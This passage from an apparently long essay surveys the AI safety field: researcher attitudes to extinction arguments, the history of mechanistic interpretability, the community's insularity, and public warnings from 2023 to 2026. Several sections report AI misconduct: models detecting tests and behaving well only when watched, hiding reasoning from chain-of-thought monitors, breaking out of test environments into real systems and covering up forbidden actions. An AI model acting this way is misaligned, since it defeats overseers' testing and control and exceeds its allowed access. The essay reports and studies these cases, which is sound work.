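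The safety researchers probably account for part of that gap. About 25 participants were familiar with scalable oversight, and roughly four of them believed in the off switch. If eight to ten of the 25 were safety researchers and none of them believed in it, the share among the others would be about 25 per cent. That is still below 41 per cent, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

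Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. *Analysis of AI Safety Surveys for Field-Building Insights* found a similar pattern in AI Impacts' data, where researchers who had thought extensively about advanced AI were more sympathetic to alignment research, but that result doesn't establish the direction of causation either.

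Researchers can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. In Field's survey, 43 per cent were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", the formal name for fitting a model by reducing its average error on examples, which most people in machine learning do routinely. In the same survey, 51 per cent expected self-preservation drives to emerge and 63 per cent were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, so at least 14 per cent accepted something close to the idea without knowing its name.

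Gates's interviews avoid part of this difficulty because nearly everyone heard the argument before judging it. About 41 per cent of interviewees had already heard of AI alignment. The published counts imply that roughly 63 per cent of them accepted the alignment claim, compared with 54 per cent of those who had not heard of it, a gap small enough to be due to chance. About half of the newcomers therefore found the claim plausible after hearing it explained, which supports Field's suggestion. But more than a third of those who had already heard of alignment rejected the claim, though some of them may have known little more than the name.

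An interviewer can also influence the answers. Gates believed the argument, debated objections and steered people away from consciousness. A doctoral student paid for the hour might call a claim valid partly out of politeness. Gates also tended not to ask people who seemed unconvinced or frustrated whether they had changed their minds or would work on alignment. One member of the team sorted most of the answers, without a systematic second check. But 83 interviewees agreed to share their anonymised transcripts, so other researchers can sort the answers again.

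A study of a general audience offers a rough parallel. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, presented counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50 to 70 per cent. That exaggerates the change, because the answers came in broad ranges. The mean rose by only six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

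Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This fits a tentative sign in Gates's data that interviews had more lasting effects on people new to the subject. However, the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the second poll was taken the same evening. Soares, who gave the talk, was also an author of the study.

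Longer exposure does not necessarily bring agreement either. Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) describes a 2023 exercise in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. After two months of engaging with each other's arguments, the groups were still far apart, so unfamiliarity with the case does not fully explain these sceptics' views. Part of the dispute was about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

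### Distrust of long theoretical arguments

Some researchers hear the whole argument, can't immediately say which step fails, and still don't believe it. They distrust long chains of reasoning about systems that nobody has built. Field describes this using Steinhardt's distinction between two approaches to AI safety. People taking the "engineering" approach start with problems in existing systems and consider which will get worse. Those taking the "philosophy" approach start with extremely advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones. One of Field's participants dismissed a reading as having "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extending a trend line from a few data points.

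This distrust has good grounds. A verbal argument can depend on assumptions that neither side notices, such as the assumption that a capable system will pursue one goal consistently. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the tacit assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI. In ordinary machine learning, a failed experiment often exposes a false assumption within days, but a false assumption in an argument about superintelligence can go uncorrected for years, even as supporters reword the argument.

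Skilled advocates can also make a false conclusion sound convincing. When Gates and Burns published their ranking, someone in the discussion suggested that advocates introduce the subject gradually, in the least controversial way. This alarmed one reader, who worried that the method would work equally well for a wrong argument. Researchers who know they are hearing the most persuasive version of a case have some reason to discount it.

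The field's history supports the same conclusion. Reviewers once had a respectable theoretical reason to doubt neural networks, but the ImageNet result in 2012 showed that it mattered much less in practice than they had supposed. A researcher who learned the subject after that could fairly conclude that theoretical objections deserve little weight until somebody tests them experimentally.

Still, distrusting an argument doesn't by itself justify an estimate near zero. Suppose a researcher would put the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent if the argument were sound and at 1 per cent if it were not, and gives it a probability q of being sound. The overall estimate is then

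0.90q + 0.01(1 − q)

If the researcher thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that the argument is sound, the answer is about 5.5 per cent, close to the median in AI Impacts' survey. The inputs are invented for illustration, and a sceptic would ask why that chance should be one in twenty rather than one in ten thousand. But the lower figure is also a confident claim, and anyone who gives it needs a reason.

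Researchers can also doubt a risk and still support precautions against it. An engineer who doubts that a severe flood will come in the next fifty years may still build a bridge to withstand one. A researcher who considers the argument weak could likewise want more people to examine it, and most of AI Impacts' survey respondents supported more safety research.

Researchers who ask for examples in real systems have named something that could change their minds. In 2022 Gates had no example of an AI system resisting shutdown to show them. By 2026 the Singapore Consensus described systems that could detect when someone was testing them. That falls short of resisting shutdown, but it matters for whether testing and oversight will catch problems, so interviewees who relied on those safeguards now have a reason to reconsider. Gates's follow-up ended in the summer of 2022, too early to find out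 whether any have.

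## Mechanistic interpretability and the safety community's separate institutions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal computations make a trained model behave as it does. Because it consists of experiments on existing models, researchers who distrust arguments about hypothetical machines have little reason to object to it. Safety researchers took it up because examining a model's internal workings might reveal that it was pursuing aims its answers concealed. It became one of the safety community's most popular subjects, and its history suggests that this community, like the mainstream, can overlook other people's work and hold on to a favourite method.

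### How researchers look inside a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect every number, but nothing indicates what the numbers mean. Researchers therefore guess what a component does, alter or remove it, and check whether the output changes as expected.

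One well-known result partly explains how language models continue repeating sequences. Given the sequence "ABABA", a model will usually predict "B". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how components called induction heads search for an earlier "A" and work with other components that look at what came after it. A complete account would also show how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

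Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and his group at OpenAI first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of posts about image recognition. At the time, researchers usually explained an image model by highlighting the pixels that most influenced its answer, but the field had begun to doubt that the highlights meant much. Olah wanted a name for more ambitious work. Members of the group later moved to Anthropic and turned to language models, comparing their work to reconstructing readable source code from a finished program.

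They soon met the difficulty that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. From 2023 the most popular remedy was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. The hope is that each feature will correspond to one idea. If x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the rewritten version and f₁, f₂ and so on are the strengths of the features, a standard version of the training minimises

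‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate rewriting, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Anthropic reported promising results with the method in 2023, and many other groups followed. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

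### The researchers who were already there

Another group of researchers, in natural language processing (the branch of AI concerned with text), had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016. They published at their own field's conferences, which are separate from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They started a workshop in 2018, and by 2020 the main language-processing conference had a separate interpretability track. Few machine learning researchers noticed this work. Saphra found that papers at ICML in 2020 cited the leading computer vision conference more than three times as often as any language-processing conference.

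When Olah's former colleagues and their followers moved from images to text, they entered this field largely without reading its literature. They mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some in the safety community argued against publishing because they feared it would help companies build more powerful models. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the two groups could easily have misread each other. The newcomers may have taken the older group's absence from their forums as a lack of interest, when many of its members did not know the forums existed.

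The groups began to clash when the newcomers submitted papers to conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, who helped found the 2018 workshop, complained that one paper ignored about five years of closely related work. Another researcher joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Credit also caused resentment. Activation patching, a common technique, copies activations from one run of a model into another to find which ones carry a piece of information. In his popular guide to the field, Nanda credited it to a 2022 paper, although two teams had used it in 2020. He also classed the technique as mechanistic but the 2022 paper as non-mechanistic.

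By then, the word "mechanistic" had at least four meanings. In the strict sense, it described research that identifies causes inside a network, and in a looser sense, any research that looks inside one. People also used it for any research that members of the new community produced, and eventually for all interpretability research. One language-processing researcher concluded that the label seemed mainly to reflect an author's social network.

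Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older field, so they were parties to the dispute. They also sorted authors into the two communities by background and connections, which makes it less surprising that they found a cultural divide. The newcomers did add something to earlier research, which had described individual components of this kind. Their work on induction heads explained how pairs of them interact. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers argued that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight than the established methods.

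The history of probing shows most clearly what the newcomers lost by not reading earlier research. A probe is a small program trained to detect some property, such as a word's grammatical role, in a model's activations. By 2019 language-processing researchers had found that some probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model, which meant that the probes were learning the task themselves. The researchers responded with better controls. Years later, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warned that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social perception in a dead salmon. Older interpretability methods have the same weakness, and the newcomers could have read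 about it.

The quarrel eased partly because the new community had money and students. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why traditional researchers adopted the fashionable name: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Student societies at several elite universities did discuss existential risk over free meals. By January 2025 people from both sides were writing together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, had contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, safety non-profits, Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University.

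### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change direction

Saphra and Wiegreffe had predicted that the safety community might turn away from the subject, and Google DeepMind's team partly did so in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and his colleagues wrote that they had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks because progress had been disappointing, and would work on problems more directly relevant to safety.

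The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately a given number of features could reproduce the activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score implied about understanding the model. The team learned more by testing the method on practical tasks. They had expected a classifier built on its features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. The method did reveal things nobody had thought to look for, such as signals inside a model for whether it can recall facts about a particular person or thing. The team decided that these findings did not justify the effort the field was putting into the method.

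Nanda and colleagues' favourite example of a better approach came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and used the difference to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model was running, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 per cent of the time. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to rule out that the intervention itself causes such behaviour. Still, a crude technique had exposed a fault in the tests, and sparse autoencoders had not done better.

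The team now advises researchers to choose a concrete task on which success would be real evidence of progress, and to try the simplest method first. This resembles the mainstream's habit of settling arguments with benchmarks, which safety researchers had often found too narrow. Nanda and colleagues share some of that worry, warning that a lie detector could score perfectly by catching models that openly write down a plan to lie, but miss any strategic deception.

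Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team has moved from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks towards research that could help safety work within 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change more to new needs than to disappointment. Models have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

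Some researchers still hope to understand neural networks fully. In 2026 Nick Cammarata, a former interpretability researcher at OpenAI who was now at the start-up Goodfire, published a 26,000-word blog post arguing that networks are more legible than people thought. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes his example of a neuron that responded to both cars and cats. He argued that the neuron, which had seemed hopelessly muddled, was detecting a V shape common to both. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understood less than 0.01 per cent of what goes on inside the best models.

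The safety community was slow to absorb outside criticism but fairly quick to act on its own negative results. The DeepMind team says it could have learned the limits of sparse autoencoders much sooner, which makes the enthusiasm for them look like inertia. But about two years passed between Anthropic's result and DeepMind's public change of course, much less time than machine learning reviewers spent rejecting neural networks.

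### Forums, training and funders

Much of the discussion behind this research took place on LessWrong, an online forum for people interested in rational thinking, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, working on alignment for a living is not enough.

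The safety community also trains its own recruits. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which has run since 2021, pairs newcomers with mentors and became one of the main routes into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. Applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and by late 2025 it was almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Such a programme can move people into a new subject much faster than a doctorate can, but it can also spread research fashions faster, because newcomers, like doctoral students, learn what their mentors find interesting.

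Most of the money comes from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and that took up AI risk early. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Between January 2024 and late 2025 it gave more than $205 million to organisations, universities and individuals working on the arrival of very powerful AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this while criticising the close ties between its funder and the researchers.

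In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues study this network as a culture with its own way of producing knowledge. They examine online forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions, and argue that each both builds the community and produces its claims. Their introduction imagines a student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and finds the forums. The student then takes a job building language models and reads the forums' research on how to make those models safer. By then the same community has shaped the student's beliefs, career, and sense of what counts as a good argument.

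Ahmed and colleagues think that outsiders need to understand this culture to evaluate its claims, because it fuses those claims with moral convictions. Knowing where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true, though, and most disciplines recruit students and shape their judgement. This community is unusual in how few independent sources of approval a young researcher meets. When one donor supports the training, the employer and the magazine that reports on both, a mistake they share could last a long time before anyone with a reason to challenge it came across it.

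### Why members avoid the main conferences

Krueger, who had criticised the mainstream for ignoring AI risk, also criticised the safety community for ignoring the mainstream. Transformer reports that in a 2023 LessWrong post he listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities usually gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were busy with other things and nobody wanted to do it.

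Difficulty writing papers is a practical problem that a co-author could solve. Wanting to talk only to existing colleagues is more damaging, because other people had something to add, including researchers who had spent years on probing. Avoiding conferences also affected how outsiders saw the community. Krueger wrote that claims popular on LessWrong led some established academics to think its users were very confident but knew little.

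Academics had been suspicious from early on. Krueger says that until quite recently most of them regarded alignment as "very fringe", and Saphra compares their wariness to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Researchers who expected that reception had good reason to publish elsewhere, but doing so gave academics fewer chances to change their minds.

### Safety and ethics researchers

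The safety community is also largely separate from AI ethics researchers, whom one might expect to be its allies. These researchers study present harms, such as biased decisions, and ask who should be held responsible for them. Many object that attention to extinction draws money and talent away from helping people whom AI is already hurting. Some safety researchers reply that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model.

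Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers write together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matching keywords came from one field's list, and as mixed otherwise.

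| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one camp, compared with about 51 per cent expected if the single-camp authors had chosen partners from among themselves at random. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels.

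Roytburg and Miller also found that contact between the camps depends on very few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. When they rewired the network at random, leaving each author with the same number of co-authors, the figure fell to 38.3 per cent, so the real network depends unusually heavily on a few people. When they kept the real network but shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of that dependence comes from the shape of the whole network and has little to do with who works in which field.

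The table also shows that about half of the repeat authors had used keywords from both lists. Some may have used a keyword only in passing, but many researchers evidently touch on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Co-authorship can't establish that, because people who disagree about what matters most would also tend not to write papers together. They also didn't compare this gap with others in the field, such as the one between computer vision and learning theory, which might be just as wide.

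### The charge of groupthink

The charge is sharpest against research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. A 2025 paper that Transformer quotes at length compares this research with the ape-language studies of the 1970s. Several teams taught apes to sign and reported that they were forming sentences, but critics who studied the recordings found that much of the signing imitated the trainers or responded to their cues. The researchers had wanted to find language and interpreted the apes' behavior generously.

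The 2025 paper warns that people worried about AI may likewise read too much into odd behaviour. A small, overlapping group of researchers wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and they already believed that very powerful AI might be near. The paper takes the risk seriously and calls for better evidence of it, and for more care in claiming that a system intended something.

The incidents that Lindsey describes weaken one part of the comparison. Experimenters who set up an artificial scenario can prompt the behaviour they are looking for, as the apes' trainers did, but nobody wanted Anthropic's models to attack real systems. Intent is still unclear in these cases. A model may cover up a forbidden action because it has a lasting aim of its own, or because training happened to reward results that looked clean. Researchers who expect scheming will find the first explanation easier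 to believe.

The charge of groupthink also extends to the choice of research subjects. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. His public criticism is some evidence against groupthink, as are the DeepMind team's abandonment of its own programme and the interviews with 17 safety experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). Most of the experts described a takeover by misaligned AI as the main danger, but some disputed the assumptions behind that story. Their answers about the community's mistakes included insularity, a lack of independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical arguments, though acknowledging these faults does not mean the community has corrected them.

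### The defence of speed and independence

Defenders of the separate institutions say much of the work would not exist without them. Federal agencies in the United States have shown little interest in funding alignment research, and a university laboratory can't afford to train a frontier model. Hobbhahn, who once asked academics for their views on AI risk and now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere.

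Work on one recent technique shows how fast the informal system can be. In 2026 Anthropic's team published the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. Someone then posted an improvement on LessWrong. In October, when a conference might still have been reviewing the original paper, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) combined that improvement with their own in *Circuits Updates* and released the code so that others could test it. Anthropic published the result with a request that readers treat it like a colleague's remarks at a laboratory meeting.

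This is a good defence of publishing before review, but mainstream researchers do that too, by posting preprints. It doesn't explain why the newcomers to interpretability overlooked several years of published work, which would have taken far less time to read than to rediscover. The argument from funding is stronger, at least for the years when academics would hardly discuss the subject. It has weakened as computer science departments have grown interested and safety donors have begun funding universities too.

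Independence from universities has also made interpretability research more dependent on companies, where much of it takes place. Conference reviewers may be erratic, but few have a commercial interest in what gets published, as companies do. From about 2022 the leading companies tightened control over what their staff could publish. One former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get approved.

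### Proposals for stricter evidence

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety research needs stricter standards than other AI research. A 99.9 per cent success rate may be excellent in ordinary machine learning, but in safety the remaining 0.1 per cent could include a catastrophe. Safety researchers also have to show that something will not happen, even though the system may behave well only when it detects a test. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, with a scoring guide that conferences, funders and laboratories could apply to papers. The code includes graded levels of disclosure, so that researchers could withhold dangerous or commercially secret details and still let others check their claims.

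None of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot study cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. If a quarter of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would include none only about 6 per cent of the time, so the practice is probably uncommon. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly. However, Navaie classified the papers alone, and the pilot had no comparison group from mainstream machine learning, where independent checks are also limited. He recognises that whoever adopted the code first would take on burdens that competitors avoided, which is a serious obstacle in a community that prizes speed.

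Evidence on other questions, such as whether chatbots manipulate their users or make them dependent, would have to come from people rather than models. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them about research with human subjects. Researchers in every discipline valued such research more than they practised it. Technical researchers preferred it to benchmarks and simulations less strongly than researchers who studied AI's social effects did, and they collaborated less with other disciplines. Some thought qualitative evidence was easy to manipulate, and one theoretical researcher feared that colleagues would dismiss human studies as women's work.

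Practical obstacles mattered more than these attitudes. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time at 2.6 and lack of funding at 2.3, compared with 1.6 for uncertainty about methods and 1.2 for doubts that the results would be useful. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a typical computational paper at under $1,000. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so their respondents were probably more open to other methods than most.

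Several interviewees described the same pressures that keep mainstream researchers away from safety. One interviewee's colleague wanted to return to benchmark work because it produced a good result in a few months. A doctoral student, whose supervisor cared only about improving scores and reaching AGI, planned to slip the questions that mattered into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research.

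## Public warnings from prominent researchers and company staff, 2023 to 2026

Talking about human extinction may damage a doctoral student's career, but a famous researcher risks much less, and a warning from one might make it easier for everyone else to take the subject seriously. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for their work on neural networks. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio warned that AI could cause human extinction, and LeCun told the public not to believe it. By 2026 the most widely heard warnings came from employees of the frontier AI companies.

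### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed it, but no leading company paused.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. He told the New York Times that he had thought general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He was also concerned because copies of a digital model can run on thousands of machines and pool what they learn by exchanging connection weights, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly through language.

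Bengio also changed his mind mainly because of the speed of progress. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or longer, but after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4 he thought it could arrive in five to twenty years. Later that year he told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that he had wondered why he and Hinton hadn't thought seriously about the danger before. He suggested that people find it very hard to accept that their life's work might threaten humanity, and said he had probably not wanted to think about that possibility.

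Few leading scientists have described their own inertia so frankly. But Bengio was explaining an opinion he had already abandoned, and it may be easier to blame psychology for such an opinion than to remember the reasons for it. When he and Hinton signed the mild open letter of 2015, they had fair grounds for thinking the danger was distant, given the systems of the time.

Both men mainly changed their view of timing, which is the first step in the argument for existential risk. Colleagues who doubted a later step, such as the claim that capable systems will seek power, therefore had less reason to follow them.

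On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat possible extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signers, which also included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Statement on AI Risk* says it is meant to let experts who take the danger seriously know how many others do too. That purpose suits a field in which people may be more worried in private than in public. It is harder to show that the warnings changed anyone's estimate of the danger, since the median in AI Impacts' surveys was 5 per cent both before and after them.

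### LeCun, Ng and other dissenters

In April 2023 LeCun and Andrew Ng held an online discussion to argue against the six-month pause. They thought language models were still far from human-level intelligence and that stopping research would delay the models' benefits. Aidan Gomez, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind these models, called it absurd to spend so much public attention on a takeover by superintelligence.

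That October Ng went further and accused large technology companies of promoting fear of extinction to obtain regulation that would burden their open-source competitors. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could talk about the threat. His reply is a good defense of his own motives, but it doesn't clear the chief executives who signed the same statement and kept their jobs.

Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, shared other ethics researchers' concern that talk of extinction diverts money and lawmakers' attention from existing harms. The early evidence gave this concern little support. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation granted her organisation $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs.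 But foundations can take months to change direction, and nobody knows what they would have given without the warnings.

LeCun has not changed his mind. In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The field's most eminent members were divided, so others in the field could not simply defer to them.

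### "Pacing the Frontier"

Some safety researchers left AI companies in protest. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. In July 2026 a much larger group spoke out without resigning.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that governments and companies might need more time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone together.

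The signers' only request was that the US government back international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Such tools might include a way for rivals to check that they are all keeping to an agreed limit. The signers named no speed or threshold and did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so a person who thought a slowdown would probably never be necessary could still want the option.

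Among them were the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, along with Amodei. In personal comments, they expressed a wide range of motives. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted it to be common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and hoped companies would voluntarily start designing it. Laura Weidinger of Google was concerned about governance and whether the technology would serve the public interest.

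### Coxon's resignation and Pachocki's doubts

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that models had broken out of their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their testing while they added safeguards, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Two warnings in September drew attention far beyond the industry.

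Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the first on 6 September. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) he predicted that AI systems would increasingly drive their own development (recursive self-improvement). He worried about OpenAI's main method of checking a model's intentions, which is to read the chain of thought it writes while working. OpenAI trains its models on the outcome of that reasoning and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so a model gains nothing directly by hiding a bad intention there.

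Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and actions that OpenAI does have to supervise. They have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. He concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and wanted governments to make those standards compulsory.

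He also argued, on the other side, that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI. He wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to remain at the frontier. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August, nine days before the essay appeared.

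Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic two days after Pachocki's essay. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but believed they had to build superintelligence first because their rivals would be less careful.

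Several of his colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that employees in more senior positions were more concerned. Paul Christiano, who had long warned of an irreversible catastrophe, joined OpenAI's board that week. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

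The blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei responded by saying he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him, and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Amodei and Coxon had both signed "Pacing the Frontier" two months earlier. They apparently shared much the same view of the danger but drew opposite conclusions about whether to keep working at Anthropic.

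Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's resignation and about a million for Sharma's. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already ruled out a pause on the day Coxon resigned, arguing that China wouldn't pause, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

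Coxon was much less famous than Hinton and his argument was not new, so neither his standing nor his argument explains the difference in reach. Lichtenberg points to public anger about data centres, which had turned into majority opposition early in 2026. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether or not it is true. By that account, the size of the audience is weak evidence of how good the warning was.

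### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They said the company used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and that it had weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

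The initial public list had about 90 signatories. Some had warned of extinction for years, including Nate Soares, Roman Yampolskiy, David Krueger and Max Tegmark. But Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, also signed (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Thomas Dietterich, who has criticized AI Impacts' survey questions, signed too.

Two other signers had recently argued against the extinction warnings. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in September that nobody needed to worry about AI killing everyone by 2030, and complained of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). The psychologist Steven Pinker had given reasons to think AI might not be so dangerous, and Alexander (2026) replied to him in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

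The list also included about a dozen mathematicians and at least seven philosophers, but few researchers who regularly publish at the main machine learning conferences, and neither Hinton nor Bengio. It is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic had spread across groups that agree on little else, but it shows almost nothing about how likely anyone on it thought extinction was.

### Why signature counts do not measure opinion

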